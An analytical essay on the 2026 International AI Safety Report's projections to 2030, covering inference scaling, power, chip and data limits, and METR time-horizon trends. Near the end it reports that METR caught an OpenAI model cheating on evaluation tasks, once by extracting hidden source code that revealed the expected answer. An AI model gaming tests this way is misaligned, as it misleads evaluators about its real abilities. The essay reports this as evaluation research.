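Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and letting a model reason step by step. In the First Key Update, Bengio credits many of the biggest recent gains to this later stage. Developers reward models for correct answers, which teaches them to work through problems in steps. They then give the models enough compute to write out long chains of reasoning or compare several solutions. Leading models generally combine the two techniques, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Pre-training still mattered, and the four largest training runs known at the time all produced models published in 2025.

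To illustrate inference scaling on its own, Bengio and colleagues plot results for s1, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025. Its scores on the AIME 24 mathematics competition and the GPQA Diamond science questions rise substantially as it uses more compute to answer. Larger training runs can't explain this, because the model itself doesn't change.

The plot shows scores against compute per question and has no time axis, so it can't provide a growth rate. A projection would also need an estimate of how much compute developers will spend on each question in 2027 or 2030, which the 2026 report doesn't give. Bengio and colleagues list compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress and describe inference scaling as a further improvement to already-trained models. They also say that most evidence for reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming,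 so even if the plot had a time axis, a growth rate taken from s1 might not apply to other kinds of work.

### What more inference costs and how long it can continue

In the 2025 report, Bengio cites two studies in which capabilities rose roughly with the logarithm of inference compute. If $I$ is the compute spent on each question, the score is approximately

$$S = s_0 + k \log_{10} I$$

Every tenfold increase in inference compute adds $k$ points to the score. If $k$ is 10, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes ten times the compute, and raising it from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times. Training compute has similarly diminishing returns, but a developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time someone asks a question.

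Bengio mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent $700,000 a day running its models in 2023, or about $256 million a year. Using ten times as much compute on every request would have cost around $2.6 billion a year, roughly five times the price of a frontier training run today. A developer can reduce this cost by saving long reasoning for questions that need it, but then the best test scores may come from a system too expensive for everyday use.

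Falling prices are the main reason to expect inference scaling to continue anyway. The price of generating a million words fell from about $25 with GPT-3 in 2022 to almost $1 with an equally capable model a year later. Bengio and colleagues add that thinner profit margins can explain some of these price drops, and that hidden reasoning makes newer models more expensive than their price per word suggests. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the long answers of an expensive one, a technique called distillation. This makes existing capabilities cheaper and spreads them more widely, but Bengio and colleagues note that it can't directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

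If hardware gives 1.35 times more compute per dollar each year, the same money buys about 4.5 times as much inference after five years, which is less than one tenfold step. If methods also become 3 times more efficient each year at answering questions, the total gain is about 1,100-fold, or three tenfold steps. However, Ho and colleagues measured that threefold rate for training, and it may not hold for inference. Any further increase requires customers to pay more per question, which they may well do for valuable problems but probably not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

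Extra compute may also stop helping at some point. In the First Key Update, Bengio describes a study in which reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity even with enough compute to work on them. Their written reasoning also showed them settling on wrong answers early, and a model that does this gains little from more time. Bengio leaves open whether new training methods will fix such flaws. The early increases in compute per question were also the easiest, because earlier models answered almost immediately and used very little. On balance, inference scaling looks more like a large jump followed by slower growth than a second exponential trend, but the evidence is limited.

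### What the missing number does to the projection

How much post-training techniques add to the projection depends on whether their gains repeat. A review of 16 such techniques, several of which use extra inference, found that they typically helped about as much as increasing pre-training compute fivefold, according to Bengio. A single gain of that size equals one year of growth in training compute and would be small next to the 243-fold uncertainty about efficiency. A new fivefold gain every year would multiply to 3,125x by the fifth year, as much as the whole projected growth in training compute. The 2026 report has no estimate that favours either case, so its input projection could be nearly complete or could leave out a driver as large as training compute.

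Adding a separate growth rate for inference scaling would risk double counting. Bengio and colleagues use GPT-5 as their example of algorithmic efficiency, but its FrontierMath result also relied on inference scaling. Some of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from extra compute used when the model runs, which the separate rate would count again.

The same overlap affects the step from inputs to capabilities. Test scores and time horizons measure finished systems, so recent trends in them already include gains from longer reasoning. Extending those trends to 2030 assumes that inference scaling, or something equally effective, will keep adding gains at the recent pace, but the projection of inputs includes no rate for inference scaling.

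## Checking the projection against power, chips and data

Training compute can keep growing only if developers can get enough electricity, chips and data. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, Bengio and colleagues judge that developers probably can until around 2030. Both reports rely heavily on one study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in 2024. Co-author Tamay Besiroglu was also in the writing group of the 2025 report.

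The researchers asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year through 2030. At that rate the largest run would reach 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. They looked at four things that might prevent this: power, chip production, data, and the delays when thousands of chips exchange results. For power and chips, they estimated the total supply in 2030, the share one developer could put into a single run, and the length of the run, which they took to be two to nine months. They then ran a simulation that varied each input over a range. The ranges came partly from data and partly from their own guesses, so the 80% intervals below are informed judgments more than statistical results.

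| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP (80% interval) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3×10<sup>29</sup> | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, several regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10<sup>28</sup> to 2×10<sup>30</sup> | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5×10<sup>30</sup> | 5,000 to 250,000 |
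| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10<sup>28</sup> to 2×10<sup>32</sup> | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays between chips | not applicable | 3×10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> | 150,000 to 5 million |

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI training in 2024, and a token is a word or part of a word. Of the four constraints on training, Epoch AI expects power to run short first and chips second. Data is the most uncertain constraint, and communication delays between chips are expected to limit training last. Given all four, Epoch AI considers a training run of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP likely to be possible by 2030.

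This almost exactly matches the 2025 report's projection of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, but it gives much less support to the 2026 report's main projection. Bengio and colleagues cite the study for the claim that compute can keep growing "at current rates", but their current rate is 5x a year, not 4x. A run with 3,000 times Grok 4's compute, or 75,000 times GPT-4's, would be 7.5 times as large as the one the study found likely to be possible. (This comparison is not from the 2026 report.) The larger run is still possible, since it falls inside the 80% interval for power across several regions. But it is close to the top, and such an interval normally leaves only about a 10% chance of anything higher.

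### Converting gigawatts into FLOP

To see what a power supply can do, it helps to work through one conversion. An H100 draws 700 watts, but the servers, network and cooling around it raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. The compute available for a run is then

$$C = \frac{P}{w} \times e \times F \times u \times T$$

Here $P$ is the power supply, $w$ is the 1,700 watts per chip, and $e$ is the improvement in energy efficiency since the H100. $F$ is an H100's speed, $u$ is utilisation and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds.

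A 5 GW campus could power 2.9 million H100s. Epoch AI expects chips in 2030 to do four times as much computation per watt, so the same power would support the equivalent of nearly 12 million H100s. Each H100 performs 2×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision, and a realistic utilisation is 40%. Over 300 days, or 2.6×10<sup>7</sup> seconds, the campus would perform about 2.4×10<sup>29</sup> operations. The study gives a rounded 2×10<sup>29</sup> for the same case. A 100-day run would perform a third as many operations.

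The power estimate depends heavily on the assumed efficiency gain. The fourfold figure comes from a trend of 1.28x a year. A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved faster, by 40% a year, which would give about 7.5x over six years. The table below applies both figures to the 2030 projections, assuming a 300-day run in each case. None of its power figures come from the International AI Safety Report.

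| Run in 2030 | FLOP | Power needed with 4x efficiency | Power needed with 7.5x efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 times Grok 4 | 6×10<sup>28</sup> | 1.3 GW | 0.7 GW |
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2×10<sup>29</sup> | 4 GW | 2 GW |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | 5×10<sup>29</sup> | 10 GW | 5 GW |
| 3,000 times Grok 4 | 1.5×10<sup>30</sup> | 31 GW | 16 GW |

These figures are probably too low because they assume a 300-day run, and a shorter run needs proportionally more power to reach the same total. Many runs now exceed 100 days, and Epoch AI expects their length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow to between 160 and 250 days by 2030.

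The 125-fold projection in the 2026 report's key information is easy to accommodate if growth starts from Grok 4, but the 3,000-fold projection fits within 16 GW only with fast efficiency gains and a very long training run.

### The change from 1–5 GW to 4–16 GW

In the 2025 report, Bengio expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 GW. A year later, Bengio and colleagues gave a range of 4 to 16 GW. The two ranges seem to measure different things, so the increase may not mean that expected demand for power more than tripled.

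The 1–5 GW range has no clear citation, but it is the same as the 2024 study's range for what a single campus could supply. The study's estimate of demand was higher, at about 6 GW. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a power capacity of 27 MW. On trend, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Better chips, lower precision and longer runs would together cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power. The 2025 report therefore appears to have presented an estimate of supply as one of demand.

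The 4–16 GW range is a forecast of demand and almost certainly comes from Epoch AI's later analysis, which has the same numbers and the same comparison with the electricity use of millions of US homes. Epoch AI produced the underlying white paper jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. In the forecast, the power needs of frontier runs, already above 100 megawatts, grow by 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The old demand estimate of 6 GW lies inside the new range. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection that also lies inside it, 9 GW for the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030. Expected demand has risen somewhat, but not threefold.

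Epoch AI forecast demand for power but did not model supply in detail, and it warns that growth on this scale may not be feasible, especially at the upper end. Bengio and colleagues leave out that warning. They argue that the United States is building enough power infrastructure to support runs "on the scale of 10 GW", and conclude that energy will likely not prevent compute from scaling before the end of the decade.

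The 10 GW figure is reasonable. The 2024 study projects that US data centre capacity will grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. This leaves 30 GW for AI, and if one company can put 26% of that into a single run, the run would have about 8 GW. Epoch AI considers more than 50 GW of US AI capacity plausible by 2030, which would allow a run of 13 GW at the same share. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. That is 35 GW based on average US generation in 2023, enough for a run of about 9 GW at the same share.

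However, the conclusion drawn from it is too strong. The 4 and 16 GW figures appear to be the 10th and 90th percentiles of the demand forecast. If they are, and the forecast is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the largest run has about a one in three chance of needing more than 10 GW, so "likely not" is still a fair description. But by the conversion above, 10 GW over 300 days gives 1,000 to 1,800 times Grok 4's compute, depending on chip efficiency. The build-out that Bengio and colleagues describe could therefore support growth of 4x a year, perhaps slightly more, but probably not the 5x a year behind their main projection.

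### Spreading a run over several sites

No single site is likely to supply 10 GW. Aluminium smelters, among the most power-intensive industrial plants, draw around 1 GW at most. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, has said that sites for a 1 GW data centre exist but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Bengio and colleagues mention two planned sites, OpenAI's Stargate data centre at 1.2 GW and Meta's in Louisiana at more than 2 GW. A 10 GW run would need about five sites the size of Meta's.

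Developers can split a run this way because training proceeds in batches. Each site processes part of a batch, and the sites exchange their updates to the model only after finishing the batch. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres. Epoch AI considered a rather extreme case, an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre around the United States. Synchronising the sites would take at least 110 milliseconds per batch, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the run could still reach 6×10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

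The amount of data the links can carry is a tighter limit. With a single network switch of the kind available in 2024, sharing one update to a very large model would take about five seconds, and the run would be limited to 3×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. More and better switches could raise this limit to between 3×10<sup>29</sup> and 2×10<sup>31</sup> FLOP by 2030. The lower end is more than the 10,000x-GPT-4 projection needs, but only a fifth of what the 3,000x run needs. More fibre would help, and it is cheap compared with the chips.

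Delays also occur inside a data centre. A model's layers have to run one after another, so each batch takes some minimum time however many chips are available. Bigger batches allow more parallel work, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so at some scale training can no longer finish in a reasonable time. The study places this "latency wall" at 3×10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, at least twice the compute of the 3,000x run.

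Epoch AI's follow-up, *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), suggests that scaling could run into trouble much earlier. It estimates that moving data begins to limit scaling at 2×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and puts the latency wall at 2×10<sup>31</sup>. The lower figure is 40 times Grok 4's compute, and developers would reach it in late 2027 if compute grows 5x a year. Aggressively increasing batch sizes may get them past it, so it is more of an engineering problem than a hard limit. In the 2025 report, Bengio warned that such limits might prevent runs 10,000 to 10 million times larger than GPT-4's. The technical supplement to the 2026 report covers power, chips and data but no longer discusses the data movement bottleneck, even though the main projection has moved closer to it.

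### Chips

Both editions state that chip production could allow training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. That is 2×10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, slightly more than the 3,000x run would need. But the 100,000x figure is above the median estimate from its source, Epoch AI, which is 9×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, or about 45,000 times GPT-4, with an interval from 5,000 to 250,000 times. The 3,000x run would need two-thirds more chips than the median projection provides, which is possible but less likely than not on the study's estimates.

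In the median projection, the largest training run uses about 100 million H100-equivalents. The researchers reached this figure by projecting that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The main obstacles to that growth come late in production. One is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. The other is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and much of the growth in supply came from converting production lines for ordinary memory. This conversion can't continue indefinitely, and it leaves less memory for other electronics.

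Processor factories take three to five years to build. A plant started in late 2026 would open between late 2029 and late 2031, probably too late for a training run in 2030. But existing plants could make more AI chips. The two million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant manufacturing process. Nvidia could outbid phone makers for more of the rest, much as Apple took around 90% of TSMC's newest process in 2023. If all of TSMC's advanced capacity went to AI chips from 2024 on, runs of 10<sup>30</sup> to 2×10<sup>31</sup> FLOP would be possible, provided packaging and memory kept up.

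Bengio and colleagues also point out that a single company can hold 10% to 40% of the world's data centre AI chips. Going from 10% to 40% only quadruples a company's compute, which is less than one year of growth at 5x per year.

If supply keeps growing at its recent rate, the projection depends heavily on such one-off gains. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the latest annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6x. If that holds for the industry as a whole and continues for five years, capacity will grow about 120-fold. A training run 3,000 times larger than Grok 4's would then need about 25 times Grok 4's share of the available computing time. A developer could get part of that increase by raising its share of the world's chips, using fewer of them for experiments and customers, or training for longer. It would probably have to push all three close to their limits to get the full increase.

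### Text, images and synthetic data

Compute and data are linked by a rule of thumb from research on scaling laws. A model makes the best use of its training compute when it has about 20 tokens of data per parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter and token. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

$$C = 6ND = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

Compute therefore rises with the square of the data, and a hundredfold larger run needs only ten times as many tokens.

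Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. Training once on all 500 trillion tokens would support a run of roughly 8×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or 4,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which is enough for the 125-fold projection from Grok 4. By the formula, the 3,000x run would need about 2.2 quadrillion tokens, more than four times the estimated total.

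Bengio and colleagues give a much lower estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and add that training datasets are approaching this limit. Under the same 20-token rule, 10 trillion tokens would support a run of only 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, barely more than GPT-4 used and a small fraction of what Grok 4 used. The largest known datasets already held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so developers must be repeating good text, using lower-quality text, adding other kinds of data, or departing from the 20-token rule. The 10 trillion figure therefore can't be a firm ceiling, and the disagreement between 10 trillion and 500 trillion is mostly about how much of the web is worth training on. Copyright may matter too, since it is most likely to restrict books and newspapers, which are among the better sources.

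Images and video are the most obvious addition to text. The internet has about 10 trillion images and a similar number of seconds of video. Counting each image or second as 22 tokens, the study adds around 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. But the right conversion could be anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, so the estimate for images and video could vary by a factor of 145. Bengio and colleagues put video alone at 1 to 10 quadrillion tokens and suggest that sensors in everyday devices could add 100 quadrillion a year. These totals are of limited use because a frame of video usually carries less meaning than a paragraph, and it is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from training on more video.

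Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, could remove the data limit. The study leaves it out of the estimates but roughly calculates how much compute it would take. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its existing one. If the existing model writes out its reasoning step by step, it uses about ten times more compute per answer and produces answers as good as those of a model trained with ten times more compute. Generating a full dataset this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. That increase is small compared with the other uncertainties, but when the study came out, nobody had shown that the method worked for the main training stage of a frontier model.

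Researchers disagree about whether training on model-generated data leads to model collapse, in which errors build up from one generation of models to the next. In the 2025 report, Bengio describes both positions. Some researchers find that performance gets worse, or that the gains quickly shrink, when developers simply train on model outputs. Others answer that developers can avoid this by mixing in human-written data, having a model rate the outputs, or including wrong answers as examples of what not to do. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about unfiltered data and the second about filtered data. The outcome depends on whether developers have a reliable way to filter.

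Synthetic data can usually be checked automatically in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. OpenAI's o1 learned largely from its own chains of reasoning, with training that favoured the successful ones. In medical research, a check might require an experiment that lasts months or years. Creative writing and strategic planning have no agreed test, and Bengio and colleagues see a risk of model collapse there. Some researchers hope to train separate models as checkers, but this is still mostly theoretical. Synthetic data will therefore probably keep large training runs supplied while favouring subjects in which models are already strong, an imbalance that a compute projection misses because it treats all tokens alike.

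### What "technically feasible" leaves out

Bengio and colleagues rely on the 2024 study when they call continued growth "technically feasible". In that study, this means that the projected supply of power, chips and data is large enough for a developer that decides to train such a model and can pay for it. The study doesn't address whether any developer will do so. The 2026 report is a little confusing on this point, because it lists investment among the constraints that the analyses considered. The study accounts for planned investment in factories and power plants, but not for a developer's willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. It also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time.

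Paying for electricity is a smaller problem than paying for chips. Gas plants cost about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, or $2,500 with equipment to capture their carbon emissions. Building 10 GW of capacity would cost $9 billion to $25 billion, compared with about $200 billion for the computing cluster. Epoch AI therefore considers even very large power supplies affordable if prices stay near their present level.

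Delays are harder to solve with money. New power plants in the United States have recently waited about five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines typically take about ten years, and transformers up to two. A plant that joined the queue in late 2026 and waited the usual five years would connect in late 2031. Political opposition and climate commitments can add to the delay. The researchers therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected. That is a cautious assumption about how much power could be built, but it still depends on the forecast supply arriving on time.

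Those forecasts have since risen. In the EPRI study *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. That projection is about 60% higher than EPRI's from 2024. Higher projections are good evidence that developers want the power, but weaker evidence that they will get it in time. In answers to questions about the projections, EPRI says that the grid can support the growth but that timing is a major challenge.

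Local conditions can also differ greatly from national totals. In Virginia, data centres already use more than 20% of the state's electricity, and Blanford expects that share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities wanted to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal would let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. A developer in that position can look for another site or build its own generators, and according to EPRI a significant number of sites are now developing their own power.

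## Turning growth in inputs into expected capabilities

Even if a developer found the power, chips and money to train a model with 3,000 times today's compute, it would be unclear what that model could do. The 2026 report relies mainly on one trend, the growing length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and on a few expert forecasts to infer abilities from inputs.

### What scaling laws predict

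Scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to a model's loss, are the closest thing the field has to a theory of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also warn that these laws describe patterns in past data and may break down at larger scales.

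Even if the scaling laws hold, they predict technical measures such as loss. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's remaining avoidable loss by 10%. A 3,000-fold increase would then cut it by about 31%. No accepted formula uses that reduction to predict whether a model could run a research project or maintain a company's software.

Specific abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. One possible reason is that many tasks require a whole series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Someone who saw only the final success rate would think that the ability had come from nowhere. (This is a simplified example and isn't from the 2026 report.)

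In the report's own example of a sudden jump, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This gain came from a new way of using the models, not from more training compute. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and whether better methods could forecast them.

### How METR measures time horizons

The report therefore turns to a trend in what finished systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI capability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of them worked at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own.

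The 170 tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and related fields. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. In one three-second task, the model has to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts to find out how long the tasks take people. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so an AI system that fails half the time on such tasks isn't necessarily doing worse than a hired professional.

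Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because the bracket is zero when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% gives the stricter horizon:

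$$t_{80} = h \times e^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons thus depends only on the slope, $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.8 to 1.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The researchers trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

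### Extending the trend to 2030

Bengio and colleagues use the 80% horizon, which they put at about 30 minutes in late 2025, and the seven-month doubling time. If the trend continues, they write, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They don't show the calculation, but it is easy to reproduce. With a starting horizon of half an hour in December 2025 and a doubling time of $d$ months, the horizon after $m$ months is

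$$H = 0.5 \text{ hours} \times 2^{m/d}$$

January 2030 is 49 months after the start, which allows seven doublings at seven months each. The table also shows a doubling time of four months, which is close to METR's more recent estimate for models released since 2023. None of the figures are from the 2026 report.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
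| December 2027 | 5.4 hours | 32 hours |
| January 2030 | 64 hours | about 2,400 hours |
| December 2030 | about 190 hours | about 16,000 hours |

The report's arithmetic is correct. Sixty-four hours is eight working days, and 190 hours is a little over the 167 hours that Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. The horizon triples during 2030, so the choice of end date affects the result more than the exact starting point does. Elsewhere the report gives the time horizon for 80% success as 25 minutes, which would lower the two results to 53 and 158 hours.

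With a four-month doubling time, the horizon exceeds a year of full-time work by January 2030 and reaches about eight years by December 2030. These numbers are hard to interpret, because few people do eight-year tasks alone and no one could time enough of them to build a test. A three-month difference in the doubling time changes the projection for the end of 2030 by a factor of 86.

Kwa and colleagues similarly projected that the 50% horizon would reach one month of work in about mid-2029. Their 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030 in one part of the paper and mid-2031 in another. If growth followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date would more likely be 2027. The intervals account for noise in the data but not for a change in the trend, which the researchers consider a larger source of uncertainty.

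The projection also extrapolates over calendar time without using the input figures, so it gives 64 hours whether compute grows fivefold a year or stops growing. If the horizon depended only on effective compute, and this grew 15x a year (5x from compute and 3x from efficiency), each seven-month doubling would require about 4.8 times more effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute growth would fall to 3.2x a year if training runs stopped getting longer. The doubling time would then rise to 8.4 months, and the horizon in January 2030 would be about 29 hours instead of 64. This calculation, which is not in the report, ignores inference scaling and many other factors, but it suggests that a moderate slowdown in compute would matter less than the uncertainty about the doubling time itself.

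### What the tasks leave out

Bengio and colleagues point out that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses. A company that let an AI system change its payment software wouldn't accept one failure in five. The fitted curve gives a rough idea of how much a stricter standard shortens the horizon. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about one-fortieth of the 80% horizon. A system with an 80% horizon of 64 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about an hour and a half. So a system that fits the forecast of days-long projects by the end of the decade could be dependable only on tasks of an hour or two. This is only an extrapolation of the curve, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

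A person can also check the work and ask the system to try again, so an 80% success rate is more useful than it sounds, at least when checking is much quicker than doing the task. But checking several days' work can take hours.

The tasks are also much less messy than real work. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or missing information. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This supports using the trend's slope even if its level is too high, although even the messiest tasks were fairly tidy compared with an ordinary office project.

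Automatic scoring hides other problems. A March 2026 METR research note found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes they reviewed, even though these changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

The horizon measures how long tasks take hired professionals who start with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the level expected from the contractors' times. If that ratio applied more widely, the 64 hours projected for January 2030 would be about 4 to 13 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. The ratio probably varies a lot between tasks, but "several days" is best understood as several days for a newcomer.

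Horizons in other kinds of work can be very different from those in software. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A software horizon of several days is therefore weak evidence of when AI systems could do several days of legal or medical work.

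### METR's measurements in 2026

A month after the 2026 report's evidence cut-off, METR (2026) replaced the set of tasks behind the trend. The new version has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 instead of 14 that take people at least eight hours. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend became steeper:

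| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With METR's new set of tasks, the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, even though the models had not changed. This made the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks can shift the doubling time by nearly a fifth, which makes a large difference to a projection to 2030.

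METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, only partly matches the report's starting point. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is close to the report's 30 minutes, but the 50% figure is about twice the report's. The 50% horizon is also more than ten times the 80% horizon, compared with the usual 4 to 6 times. The two horizons can evidently diverge for a while, so a record at 50% doesn't guarantee much progress at 80%.

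Newer models exceeded the seven-month trend. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour. A correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but the 80% horizon was still well above the 37 minutes that the seven-month trend gives for that month. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Six months of growth from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new tasks would give less than 10 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, and about 15 hours if it doubled every four.

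On this evidence, a doubling time of seven months looks too long for the period since 2024. But the faster pace may not last until 2030. The growth since 2024 coincides with the spread of reasoning models, and if much of that growth was a one-time gain, the doubling time could lengthen again.

METR can no longer measure the best models well, and it now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the new set of tasks nearly saturated. Human attempts provide the times for only 5 of that set's 31 longest tasks. The old set had no task longer than 30 hours, so the International AI Safety Report's projection for 2030 already concerned tasks longer than any used to estimate the trend.

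METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the estimate by the equivalent of more than two and a half years of growth, at a doubling time of seven months.

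Kwa and colleagues assume that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, drops that assumption and estimates the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, but elsewhere it rises roughly as Kwa and colleagues assumed. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

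In the year before the report, the 80% horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about 30, which was within the easy stretch. The report's projection starts where that stretch ends, so its seven-month doubling time could be too optimistic. But the 50% horizon has already passed the easy stretch without slowing down. On METR's new tasks, it rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling in under four months. The 80% horizon may also keep its pace, though models would have to improve faster to make up for the harder tasks.

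### Forecasts for mathematics and science

Outside software, the International AI Safety Report has less to extrapolate from. For mathematics, it uses the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, quoting experts' median forecasts of 55% on the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. These medians imply that progress would continue but not accelerate, with a gain of 20 percentage points over three years.

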